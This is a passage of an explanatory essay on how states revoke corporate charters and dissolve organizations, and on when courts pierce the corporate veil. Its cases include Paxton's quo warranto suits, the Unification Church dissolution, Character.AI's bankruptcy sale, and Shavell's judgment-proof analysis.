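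In a burst of activity in 2018 and 2019, Delaware sought to end 19 of the roughly 1.5 million entities registered there. Four were the Backpage LLCs, which belonged to a business that had closed, and most of the other fifteen were shells that existed to hold or move money.

Cases in which a state revoked the charter of a large operating company are much harder to find. The clearest examples come from the campaigns against the trusts around 1900, when states also sued the sugar and oil combinations. Since then, no US state seems to have revoked the charter of a major company that was still operating. Small operating organizations, such as the Illinois medical college, fall in between, and nobody knows how many of them lost their charters.

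Counting judgments would miss companies that gave in before the court ruled, as the tobacco organizations did. But a threat of revocation works only if the target believes the state might carry it out, and for a century large companies have had little reason to believe that.

### Why states rarely use the power

The usual objection is that revocation punishes the wrong people, since workers can lose their jobs and shareholders their savings over decisions they knew nothing about. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 made this fear vivid. The journalist David Dayen, who called in 2017 for the dissolution of the bank Wells Fargo, replied that the danger would push shareholders to supervise their companies properly. That is plausible for a founder with a controlling stake but less so for someone who owns a tiny share of the bank through a pension fund, and it doesn't address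 the harm to workers.

A state can end a corporation without closing its factories. A receiver can sell the working business to a new owner, pay the creditors and keep most of the staff. If the business sold for less than the old shareholders' shares had been worth, they would bear the loss. But the buyer may also acquire the managers and habits that caused the trouble, and this risk grows as a court preserves more of the business to protect the people who depend on it.

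Attorneys general can also seek a fine or an injunction, which usually requires less proof about the company's overall conduct and can target the specific harmful practice. Revocation makes more sense against a company whose entire business is illegal, or one that has treated repeated fines as a business expense. Even then, a large company can afford years of appeals.

Attorneys general also have political reasons not to seek dissolution. An elected attorney general who tried to dissolve a big employer would have to answer for the lost jobs, while one who declines a petition, as Lungren did, need not explain why. Delaware has another reason for caution, since incorporation fees fund a large share of its budget. When the state announced the 2019 suits, its attorney general said it was proud of its "central role in the business community" and had to protect that role from abuse. Dissolving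 money launderers' shell companies helps Delaware's reputation, but dissolving a well-known public company might lead others to incorporate elsewhere.

#### Letting citizens sue

Some reformers want to take the decision to sue away from attorneys general. Free Speech For People (2015), an advocacy group, published a model law that would let citizens and shareholders bring revocation suits themselves. The plaintiffs would have to allege that the company had committed three different felonies within ten years. The court's powers and procedures would stay the same.

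This would have solved the Unocal coalition's immediate problem if it could allege the felonies. But the judge could still have chosen a milder remedy, and Engoron's reversal suggests that a judge might do so. Because the threshold requires only an allegation, a rival or political opponent could also put a company's existence in question before it had been convicted of anything. Requiring three convictions would be safer, but prosecutors, instead of the attorney general, would then control access to the court.

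### Political use

Governments have used revocation against their opponents for centuries. In 1683 Charles II won a quo warranto case that stripped the City of London of its charter and let him control its officials. Parliament reversed the judgment only in 1690, after his brother James II had lost the throne. In 1956 Alabama sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. State courts kept it out until the US Supreme Court ended the ban in 1964.

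The latest example concerns Annunciation House, a Catholic network of migrant shelters in El Paso, Texas. On 7 February 2024 the office of Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, demanded its records, including information about the people it had served. The organization challenged the demand in court the next day. Within days, Paxton was seeking to shut it down, alleging that it harboured and smuggled migrants (Ramirez, 2026, *After nearly 3 years, AG Ken Paxton drops fight*). Its director replied that it took in people whom US immigration authorities had already processed and released.

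A district judge blocked Paxton that July and called the records demand "a pretext to justify its harassment" of the staff and migrants (quoted in Ortiz, 2026, *Paxton Waves White Flag, Drops Politically-Motivated Lawsuits Against Immigrant Advocacy Groups*). The Texas Supreme Court reversed the judge in May 2025, holding that the attorney general had the authority to bring a quo warranto case and that it was too early to judge the accusations.

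Paxton had meanwhile sued FIEL, a Houston group that advocates for immigrant families, mainly over its public statements on immigration policy. A trial judge refused to close the group, but an appeals court later let the case continue.

Paxton's office dropped both cases on 9 November 2026, six days after he lost an election for the US Senate. The dismissals prevent the state from bringing the same claims again. Nathan Johnson, the Democrat elected to succeed him, had said he would review Paxton's lawsuits. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson had signalled he would not continue some of the more controversial ones. One of FIEL's lawyers said in MALDEF's *Texas Drops Lawsuit Seeking to Shut Down Houston Nonprofit* (2026) that no earlier Texas attorney general had used quo warranto against nonprofits in this way.

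Neither organization lost its charter, but both spent more than two years defending it. The attorney general's discretion to reject a hostile petition had protected Unocal, but it did not protect these organizations when the attorney general wanted to act against them. Small nonprofits are also easier targets than oil companies because they have less money for lawyers and fewer people depend on them for a living.

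The director of Annunciation House wants the legislature to prevent another such case. One way would be to let an attorney general seek revocation only after a criminal conviction or another court's finding of serious wrongdoing. That rule would have allowed Delaware's suits against Manafort's and Cohen's companies but blocked the case against Annunciation House from the start. It would also slow revocation, since the state would have to wait for a separate case to end before seeking it.

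## Closing an organization through courts and registries

States rarely revoke a charter for misconduct, but companies close all the time. Britain dissolved 156,515 of them between April and June 2026, according to *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026), a bulletin from Companies House, the national company registry. Just over half closed at their owners' request. Most of the others had stopped filing paperwork, and very few closed because the government had persuaded a court they were harming the public.

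### When owners fall out

Owners who agree can close a solvent British company by sending the registry a form. A court gets involved when they disagree, for example when two equal sides are deadlocked and cannot choose a board, or when the majority is oppressing a minority owner by shutting him out of the business and its profits.

The two men in *Ebrahimi v. Westbourne Galleries* (1972) had run a carpet business as equal partners before turning it into a company. One brought in his son, and father and son then voted the other founder off the board. The company's rules allowed this, but the House of Lords ordered the company wound up as "just and equitable" because the founders had formed it on the understanding that both would help run it.

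American courts often steer such cases towards a sale. In New York, an owner with a fifth of the votes in a closely held company can petition to dissolve it over oppression, but the other owners have 90 days to end the case by electing to buy the petitioner out at fair value. A contested case can take much longer. One of the two founders of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to break their deadlock in 2014. The court ordered a sale in 2015, and her co-founder finished buying her out in 2018.

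No official series seems to count these cases separately. They protect owners from each other, so they help the public only by accident.

### Winding up in the public interest

Britain also has a power similar to charter revocation. Under section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986, a government minister can ask a court to wind up a company if an official investigation suggests this would be in the public interest. The judge again decides whether winding up is just and equitable. The company can be solvent, and the minister does not have to prove a crime.

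The Insolvency Service, a government agency, carries out most of these investigations and can demand documents from a company while it is still trading. In the year to March 2026 it concluded 185 of them, and courts wound up 52 companies as a result, or about one in 100,000 on the register (Insolvency Service, 2026). There were 3,730 compulsory liquidations of all kinds in England and Wales in 2025, most of them over unpaid debts, according to the Insolvency Service's *Company Insolvency Statistics December 2025*.

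The agency had about 67 investigations open at a time, which implies that each took four or five months on average. The court case takes more time, but if money is disappearing, a judge can appoint a provisional liquidator soon after the government files its petition, sometimes without warning the company. The managers then lose control months before the final hearing.

The public-interest test can cover harmful conduct that no law forbids. In 2015 the High Court wound up PAG Management Services, which sold a way to avoid the tax on empty commercial buildings. Its clients leased their buildings to shell companies and put the shells into liquidation, because a company in liquidation did not owe the tax. The judge considered this a misuse of the insolvency system, whether or not it was legal. Related companies later sold a modified scheme, and the courts refused to wind them up in 2019 and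 again in 2020.

### Removal from the register

Most British companies that are closed involuntarily are struck off the register. The registrar can start the process if it suspects that a company has stopped trading, usually because the company has not filed its accounts or yearly statement, or has no directors. The registrar writes to the company twice. If nobody answers, a notice appears in the *Gazette*, the official journal, and two months later the registrar can remove the company. The process involves no judge and takes about three months at its quickest.

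Companies House struck off 67,815 companies in this way between April and June 2026, even though an outage interrupted its work in June. At that rate it would remove about 270,000 a year, or one company in twenty. The registry strikes off about 5,000 companies for every one that a court winds up in the public interest.

US states have a similar procedure, which they usually call administrative dissolution. Each September, Florida dissolves companies that have not filed the annual report due in May. In Delaware, a corporation's charter becomes void after a year of unpaid franchise tax. Totals for the large states are hard to find.

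Companies face these removals for failing to file, so a fraudulent company can avoid them by filing on time, while a harmless one may be removed after its only director dies. The removals are also easy to reverse. A Delaware corporation can revive its charter by paying what it owes. In Britain, a former director or shareholder can usually have a company restored within six years by filing the missing documents and paying any penalties, and the law then treats the company as if it had never been dissolved. Britain restored only 1,642 companies between April and June 2026, which suggests that the owners of most struck-off companies had abandoned them.

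Restoration can help a company's victims too. Nobody can sue a company that no longer exists, and any property it still held passes to the Crown. A creditor or an injured worker can therefore ask a court to restore the company so they can sue it.

Some directors welcome having their company struck off, because a liquidator would examine its books and the registrar does not. Since December 2021 the Insolvency Service has been able to investigate directors of companies dissolved without liquidation. But of the 1,044 directors it disqualified in 2025/26 for unfit conduct in insolvent or dissolved companies, only three had run a dissolved company.

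Companies House has begun to use the register against suspected criminals. City AM's *Companies House crackdown* reported that about 11,500 firms lost their registration within a year, after police and officials targeted suspicious registered addresses. Companies House's *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026) describes a new power to strike off some companies faster. The registry has used this power sparingly so far, issuing 183 first notices under the fast procedure between April and June 2026, compared with 126,036 under the ordinary one. It is much easier to prove that an address is false than to prove fraud, but a careful fraudster can avoid giving a false address.

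### Charities

American attorneys general close charities much more readily than businesses. A charity has no shareholders who would lose their investment, and the attorney general is already responsible for protecting the public's interest in its money. The court can give whatever is left to another charity with a similar purpose, so the work can continue without the people who abused the original charity.

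Many of the targets are small, and some barely function as organizations. In October 2026 Minnesota's attorney general announced a settlement that required Auto Tech Donations, a nonprofit that collected used cars, to dissolve. According to the attorney general's *Attorney General Ellison dissolves vehicle donation nonprofit for noncompliance* (2026), the nonprofit had no functioning board, and its president had resold donated vehicles for his own benefit. He must repay the donors and can never again run a Minnesota nonprofit.

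NASCO's *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2026), a selection of cases from state charity regulators, includes several others. In January 2026 officials in Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia shut down two youth clubs whose adult leaders sent children door to door to sell candy and kept the proceeds. Oregon is suing to dissolve a disaster relief group, alleging that its leader diverted nearly $837,000. New York filed a similar suit in August against Healing for Heroes, a veterans' charity. The state alleges that the charity held only four retreats, all for board members and their friends and families, according to The Post-Journal's *Shut Down Sought* (2026).

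Judges sometimes refuse to dissolve even a small charity. Oklahoma prosecutors have charged the founder of the OkCity Crisis Nursery and at least eight employees with felonies, and investigators say they found more than $69,500 in personal spending on the charity's account. The state's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the nursery and give its assets to the YWCA. The nursery replied that laws and injunctions already prevented further misuse. In November 2026 the judge refused to dissolve it, according to Focal News' *Judge Blocks Attorney General's Move to Dissolve OkCity Crisis Nursery* (2026). The court will still decide where the remaining money goes, so the charity could continue to exist legally but lose its assets.

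In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group with millions of members, accusing its leaders of spending its money on themselves. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen threw out the request for dissolution but let the rest of the case proceed. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the NRA and its members, that milder remedies could address it, and that dissolution could interfere with the members' rights to free speech and assembly.

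The milder remedies were substantial. In February 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's longtime leader, had cost it $5.4 million. He had already repaid about $1 million and had to repay the rest. Cohen later barred him from paid work for the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor.

Cohen's approach makes sense when members have a legitimate use for an organization and its leaders are stealing from it. It would not help if the members supported the harmful conduct, because they could choose new leaders who would continue it.

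### The Unification Church

The Unification Church, a religious movement founded in South Korea, had money, committed followers and good lawyers when Japan's government set out to dissolve its Japanese corporation. Former members had accused it for decades of pressuring followers into ruinous donations. According to JURIST's *Japan district court orders disbandment of controversial Unification Church* (2025), Japanese courts had found against it in 32 civil cases, and since 1980 it had paid 2.2 billion yen in damages and more than 20 billion yen in settlements.

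The government acted only after the assassination of Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister, in July 2022. The man who shot him believed that Abe had ties to the church. The education ministry investigated and asked a court for a dissolution order in October 2023. The Tokyo District Court granted it in March 2025, but the church's appeal kept it from taking effect. The Tokyo High Court upheld the order on 4 March 2026. It took effect immediately, and a court appointed a liquidator the same day (Adnkronos, *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order*, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected the church's last appeal on 22 June.

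The church therefore kept control of its property for 29 months after the ministry went to court. Parliament put some limits on that control in December 2023 with a law that let the government require advance notice before the church sold real estate. Japan had moved much faster against Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Officials applied to dissolve it that June, and the Supreme Court confirmed the order in January 1996.

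Aum's leaders had committed murder, whereas the case against the Unification Church rested on civil wrongs. Adnkronos' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* (2026) notes that no Japanese religious corporation had previously received a final dissolution order on that basis. Introvigne, in *Japan’s Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*, objects that the government reinterpreted the law to reach a result that lawyers had once thought impossible. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida did tell parliament in October 2022 that civil wrongs could not justify dissolution, then reversed himself the next day. But the Supreme Court accepted the broader reading in a separate case in March 2025, and the church's court losses, which go back decades, are better evidence of harm than most dissolution cases have.

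After dissolution, the Unification Church's followers can still worship together as a voluntary association, but the church loses its tax privileges and corporate property. The church had assets of about 118.1 billion yen, while some 1,559 people claimed losses of about 20.4 billion yen, according to Particle News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution, Triggering Liquidation*. The liquidator could have a large surplus after paying claims unless many more victims come forward. Japanese newspapers have reported that the church decided in 2009 to leave any surplus to an affiliated religious group in Hokkaido.

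### What happens after the order

In a British compulsory winding up, the court's order starts a process that can last for years. A public official called the official receiver takes over from the directors. Nobody can sue the company without the court's permission. Any transfer of its property since the date of the petition is void unless the court approves it, which makes it harder for the owners to move assets out of the company while the case is pending.

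The liquidator gathers the company's assets, including any claims it has against its directors, and invites creditors to submit their claims. Lenders with a mortgage or similar security over particular assets are paid first from those assets. The costs of the liquidation come next, then certain wages and taxes, then ordinary creditors, who usually include people the company has injured. Shareholders receive anything left over. The company dissolves about three months after the liquidator finishes. Delaware law keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for at least three years so that it can settle its debts and lawsuits.

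A liquidator's job is to get a good price for the creditors, and the liquidator can keep a business running for a while if that will bring in more money. A bakery with staff and customers, for example, may sell for more than its ovens alone. But seeking a good price can conflict with the reason for closing a harmful company. If the company's most valuable asset is the product that did the damage, the creditors gain from selling it to someone who will keep using it.

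In the United States, a company in trouble with regulators may reach bankruptcy court before any state asks to dissolve it. In November 2025 California's attorney general ordered Flipcause, an online donation platform, to stop operating because it had failed to pass on millions of dollars to small charities. Flipcause filed for bankruptcy in Delaware and listed those charities as unsecured creditors owed $29 million. It filed under chapter 11, which normally leaves the existing managers in charge. California persuaded the court to move the case to chapter 7, under which an independent trustee takes over and sells the assets.

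### Character.AI's models and chats

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. Several families sued its developer, Character Technologies, over teenagers who had harmed or killed themselves after using it (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company filed for chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, apparently before any state had tried to dissolve it. It proposed to sell nearly everything it owned under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which can give a buyer the assets "free and clear" of claims against the seller. People with claims are then left to share the money from the sale.

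Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and other users in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They set nine conditions. The company's draft sale contract contained none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

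On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder for its app, AI models and chats: Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company formed the day before, which offered $10 million. Under the contract they signed, described by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the chats would move to the buyer without users' consent, and the buyer would not be liable for anything the chatbots had told people before the sale. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about privacy, age checks and minors would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after that.

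The coalition, by then 42 attorneys general, filed a formal objection on 23 November. More than 21 million US accounts were for sale, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some of the chats concerned self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and each was linked to the user's profile and IP address. The attorneys general warned that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell the chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Yet Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

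The judge let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding on condition that it reveal its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million and won the auction, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

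The attorneys general probably helped keep the children's accounts out of the sale, since the change followed their objections. The buyer would still get adults' chats and the AI models. It says it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards, and it will have to obey the same laws as any other company. But people harmed before the sale would have no claim against the buyer, only a claim to a share of what is left of the old company.

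Some AI assets are harder to sell. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that an AI company may depend on models, data or software licensed from others, and bankruptcy law can prevent it from transferring a non-exclusive licence unless the owner agrees. This gives the owner, but not the public, a veto, which the owner might use to protect its business or demand a higher fee.

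To stop a harmful model from being used, a court or regulator would have to act against the model itself. In a 2021 settlement, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures.

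## Making owners pay for the company's debts

When a company cannot pay for the harm it has done, its victims can ask a court to set aside limited liability and make the owners pay. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. It can reach money that dissolution cannot, because the owners have taken that money out of the company or never put it in. US courts pierce the veil fairly often when one or two people own a company and less often when another company owns it. They appear never to have done so against the ordinary shareholders of a publicly traded company.

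### Why a bigger penalty may change nothing

A company that cares only about money weighs what it gains from a harmful act against what it expects to lose. Call the gain g, the penalty F, the chance of having to pay it p, and the company's reachable assets A. The company cannot lose more than it has, so the penalty deters it only if

p × min(F, A) > g

where min(F, A) is the smaller of F and A.

Suppose a chemical company can save $2 million by leaving out a safety system, but doing so creates a 10% chance that it will owe $50 million for a leak. If the company had $50 million, its expected loss would be $5 million, and it would install the system. But it has only $10 million, so its expected loss is $1 million, which is less than it saves by leaving the system out. Doubling the damages to $100 million makes no difference, because the company would still lose only $10 million. It would install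 the system if the chance of having to pay rose above 20%, or if it had more than $20 million to lose.

The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986). He calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes for the harm it causes. He points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

In his model, a company can spend x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause harm L, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. Now suppose the company is liable for every accident and indifferent to risk, but its assets A are smaller than L. It will minimize x + p(x)A instead, so it will spend too little on care, or nothing if its assets are low enough. It may also enter a dangerous business that it would have avoided if it had to pay for all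 the damage.

The problem is milder when a company is liable only for negligence. Taking proper care then frees it from liability, so care may be worthwhile even for a company that could not pay damages in full. The chemical company still would not install the safety system, because the system costs twice the company's expected loss.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory, so that companies must take account, through the premium, of the harm they are likely to cause. But Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are.

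Governments can instead require a minimum level of assets, as in some proposals for AI-run companies, but this can exclude useful businesses. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected harm is about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude an operator with less than that who could easily afford the $100,000.

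### The American test

Veil piercing lets creditors collect a company's debts from its owners. Most US states apply some version of a two-part test. The owner must have controlled the company so completely that it had no real separate existence, and treating the two as separate must lead to fraud or injustice. An unpaid debt alone does not usually count as injustice, because every creditor who asks a court to pierce the veil has one.

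Judges use a long list of factors to decide whether a case meets the test. *Finding Order in the Morass* (Macey and Mitts, 2014) collects many of them from court opinions. They include starting the company with too little money, skipping formalities such as proper records, mixing the company's money with the owner's, and draining its assets. Some courts count it against the owner if the company paid no dividends, while others treat paying dividends as a warning sign. Judges also call companies "alter egos" or "instrumentalities" of their owners, which mostly restates the conclusion. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained in 1926 that the subject was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor".

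The best-known case about a thinly funded business is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. A taxi had run down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to a company with two cabs and $10,000 of liability insurance, the minimum the law required. William Carlton owned shares in that company and nine others like it. Walkovszky sued the driver, Carlton and all ten companies, alleging that the companies operated as a single business.

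The court dismissed the claim against Carlton but let Walkovszky try again. It reasoned that if the ten companies were one business, Walkovszky might be able to collect from all ten, but not from their owner on that basis. To collect from Carlton, he would have to show that Carlton had run the business as his own, without regard to the companies. The court added that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented, arguing that Carlton had deliberately given the companies too little money to pay for accidents that were bound to happen. Walkovszky later amended his complaint to allege that Carlton had run the fleet in his personal capacity, and the courts let that version proceed.

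Carlton had kept A in the inequality small for every cab, and the court found nothing wrong with that in itself. Limited liability would not have protected him if he had been driving the taxi, because people remain liable for their own acts.

### The English rule

English courts pierce the veil in even fewer circumstances. In *Prest v. Petrodel Resources* (2013), a divorce court had awarded Yasmin Prest £17.5 million and ordered companies controlled by her husband to transfer several houses to her. Lord Sumption wrote in the UK Supreme Court that a judge may pierce the veil only when someone deliberately uses a company he controls to evade an existing legal obligation. Some of his colleagues were reluctant to rule out every other case.

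*Jones v. Lipman* (1962) shows what the rule covers. A man agreed to sell his house, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he had acquired for the purpose. The court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale. Michael Prest had not used his companies this way, since they had owned the houses since long before his marriage broke up. The court in his case inferred that the companies held the houses on trust for him, so his wife could get them without the court piercing the veil.

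The English rule would not help someone in Walkovszky's position, because Carlton owed him nothing when Carlton set up the companies, and arranging a business to limit future claims is not evasion. Dignam and Oh (2018), in *Disregarding the Salomon Principle*, examined 213 UK cases from 1885 to 2014 and found that courts had disregarded the company's separate legal personality at a low rate, which had recently declined.

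### How often US courts pierce

Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), the first large count, examined 1,583 reported US cases decided through 1985 and found that courts had pierced the veil in 40% of them. This suggested that veil piercing was less rare than Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel had claimed in 1985, when they wrote that it was like lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Peter Oh (2010), in the *Texas Law Review*, extended the search to 2006 and found a rate of 49% across about 2,900 cases. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) reports that rates have fallen since Thompson's study but finds no significant downward trend in the later data.

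The 40% and 49% figures do not measure a creditor's chance of holding the owner liable by suing, because most lawsuits never produce a written opinion. The two sides tend to settle when they can predict the outcome, so judges mostly decide close cases. According to one well-known theory of litigation, plaintiffs will win about half of those, almost regardless of the law.

Suppose, for example, that 100 creditors sue to pierce the veil. Of these, 66 settle and 20 lose or give up without an opinion. Judges write opinions in the other 14 and pierce the veil in six of them. Someone who studies the opinions will report a piercing rate of 43%, although judges pierced the veil in only 6% of the suits.

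*Disputing Limited Liability* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2010) avoided much of this problem by starting from complaints instead of opinions. It followed 690 federal lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2005 and recorded the outcome of each motion about piercing the veil. Only about 10% of these motions ended with a court piercing the veil on the merits, or 20% if default judgments are included, which courts enter when the defendant does not respond. About two-thirds of the suits settled.

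A piercing claim can help a creditor even if no court rules on it. In nearly 78% of the suits Boyd and Hoffman studied, the creditor won or the parties settled while the piercing claim was still pending. They take this as a sign that the claim had some value, but the measure is generous because nobody knows how much the claim added to each settlement. Their sample also leaves out cases that stayed in state court, and like every other study, theirs misses victims who never sued because they assumed there was nothing to collect.

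### What persuades judges

Walkovszky ought to have a stronger claim than a bank, which can charge more interest or demand a personal guarantee before it lends. Yet Thompson found that courts pierced in 42% of contract cases and only 31% of tort cases, which involve injuries and other civil wrongs. This is partly because contract cases often involve an owner who misled the creditor, and courts almost always pierce when they find that. But the gap remained when he removed those cases. The two categories also overlap, and Boyd and Hoffman found both kinds of claim in nearly a fifth of the suits they studied.

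Macey and Mitts used machine learning to analyse the wording of 9,380 federal and state opinions, looking for the real reasons courts pierce the corporate veil. They conclude that courts do so for three purposes: to carry out the aims of a statute, to stop owners from obtaining credit by misrepresentation, and to stop owners of failing companies from taking assets for themselves or favoured creditors. Having too little capital was a poor predictor of piercing, and they found no case in which it was the only real ground.

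The most recent count, Gevurtz's *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2025), also found more order than critics of the doctrine expected. It examined more than 300 decisions, from a period of almost four years, that upheld piercing. In about three-quarters, the court could reasonably have found that the owner had deceived creditors or improperly removed the company's assets. This is a good defence of the judges, but it also suggests that an owner who is honest with his lenders, keeps good records and gives a dangerous company very little money has less to fear from piercing, even though he is the kind of owner who poses the danger in Shavell's model.

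### Shareholders and parent companies

Thompson found nine attempts to make a public company's shareholders liable for its debts and Oh found four, all of which failed. Someone who owns a few hundred shares of an oil company does not control it, so the first half of the American test protects her. The closest to an exception is *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), in which the US Supreme Court made the shareholders of a bank holding company, apparently several thousand of them, contribute to the debts of a failed bank. But a federal statute then made bank shareholders liable for an extra amount, and the Court was stopping them from using a holding company to avoid that liability.

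Owners of small companies are much more exposed. In Thompson's sample, courts pierced in 50% of cases against companies with a single individual shareholder and 35% of those against private companies with more than three. In the federal suits, Boyd and Hoffman estimate that a creditor had about an 80% chance of winning a given motion about piercing if the company had fewer than 300 employees, and less than 20% if it had more than 2,100, though their sample included few large companies. Many of these wins only allowed the claim to continue. Boyd and Hoffman concluded that a defendant could do very little to protect itself, apart from being very big.

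Oh found that courts pierced in 41% of cases against corporate owners and 52% of those against individuals. Some studies of later cases found much lower rates for parent companies, such as 16% in McPherson and Raja's (2010) sample of cases from 1996 to 2005. Yet parents ought to be easier targets than individuals, because they usually have the control that a small shareholder lacks, and their own investors keep limited liability even if a court makes the parent pay its subsidiary's debts.

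One likely reason is that parent companies have better lawyers, who make sure each subsidiary has its own accounts and board minutes. Boyd and Hoffman could not observe this directly, so they looked at whether a company had registered outside the state where it mainly operated, which suggests professional advice. Creditors were about ten percentage points less likely to succeed against companies that had.

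A creditor can sometimes hold a parent company liable without piercing the corporate veil, by showing that the parent did the damage itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent could be directly liable for pollution if it had operated its subsidiary's plant. Ordinary supervision of the subsidiary was not enough. The rule gives a cautious parent a reason to let the subsidiary run a dangerous plant, though the subsidiary may have less money and expertise.

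### Does piercing change how companies behave?

By the time a court considers piercing, the harm has happened and the company has usually run out of money. Piercing could still prevent harm if owners expect it. Let B be the owner's own assets and q the chance that a court pierces once the company cannot pay. If F is larger than A, the expected loss to the company and its owner together is

p × [min(F, A) + q × min(F − A, B)]

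Suppose the owner of the chemical company has $30 million elsewhere. If q is 10%, the expected loss rises from $1 million to $1.3 million, and it is still cheaper to leave out the $2 million safety system. If q is 40%, the expected loss is $2.2 million, and the owner will install it. So it matters a great deal whether the true chance is closer to the rate in the federal suits or the rate in reported opinions, although neither rate measures a particular owner's risk.

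The owner can also lower q cheaply, without making a leak less likely, by holding board meetings, keeping separate bank accounts and telling lenders clearly that only the company will repay them. Piercing probably deters some owners from emptying a company that is in trouble, since that is one of the surest ways to lose the shield. This helps keep A from shrinking, but it does not require the owner to provide enough money in the first place.

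The studies that count veil-piercing cases measure what courts do, so they can't show whether veil piercing makes companies safer. The nearest evidence comes from the oil industry. A large company can try to limit its liability by hiring a contractor with few assets for dangerous work. But the contractor then has little reason to be careful, and its accidents may cost the large company more than it saves. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that oil companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 increased their potential liability. Companies seem to respond to liability they expect to bear. Veil piercing is much harder to predict, so its effect is probably weaker.

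### Unlimited liability for torts

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed replacing this unpredictable remedy with a rule, which they restate in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (1992). If a company owed more in tort damages than it was worth, each shareholder would pay part of the shortfall in proportion to her shares. Lenders and other creditors who chose to deal with the company would still have no claim on its owners.

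If the chemical company owed $50 million and could pay only $10 million, someone with 1% of its shares would owe $400,000, and someone with a thousandth of 1% would owe $400. If victims could instead collect the whole $40 million from the richest shareholder, every investor would have to worry about how much money the others had, and ordinary share trading would be difficult. Under the proportional rule, investors would pay less for shares in a company with large uninsured risks, so managers would have a reason to reduce those risks before anyone was hurt.

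California had a broader version of this rule until 1931, under which each shareholder owed a proportional share of all the company's debts. Thompson notes that it is uncertain how often creditors used it, so California's experience is weak evidence of how well the rule worked as a deterrent.

Two critics replied to the proposal in 1992. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that courts would struggle to collect, partly because a state court may have no authority over shareholders who live elsewhere. Joseph Grundfest argued that financial markets would defeat the rule, since investors whom American courts cannot easily reach would buy the shares in dangerous companies. Hansmann and Kraakman answered both. A federal law could solve many of the problems Alexander raised. Grundfest's objection is harder to meet, because those purchases would move the judgment-proof problem from the company to its shareholders.

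Others doubt there is much of a problem to solve. Schley, writing in the *Chapman Law Review*, calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. By contrast, LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, cites an estimate that the risks companies shift onto other people cost the US economy 20% of its output. That figure is hard to believe, but some victims do go largely uncompensated. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, and the trust that compensates its victims has at times paid only about 5% of a claim's assigned value. Victims of small companies are harder to find because a lawyer has little reason to sue a business that cannot pay.

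LoPucki proposed a federal statute that would hold liable whoever ultimately controlled a company when it committed a wrong, instead of every shareholder. That person would be liable for the damage even if they owned no shares and had given up control before the victim was hurt. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. The statute would probably have made Carlton liable, while small investors would owe nothing. It would also place liability on someone able to change what the company does. Shavell thought that making other people liable reduces risk only if they have that ability and have assets of their own to lose. A controller with no money, or with money that no court can find, would therefore be as hard to deter as the company.

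## Holding directors and officers personally liable

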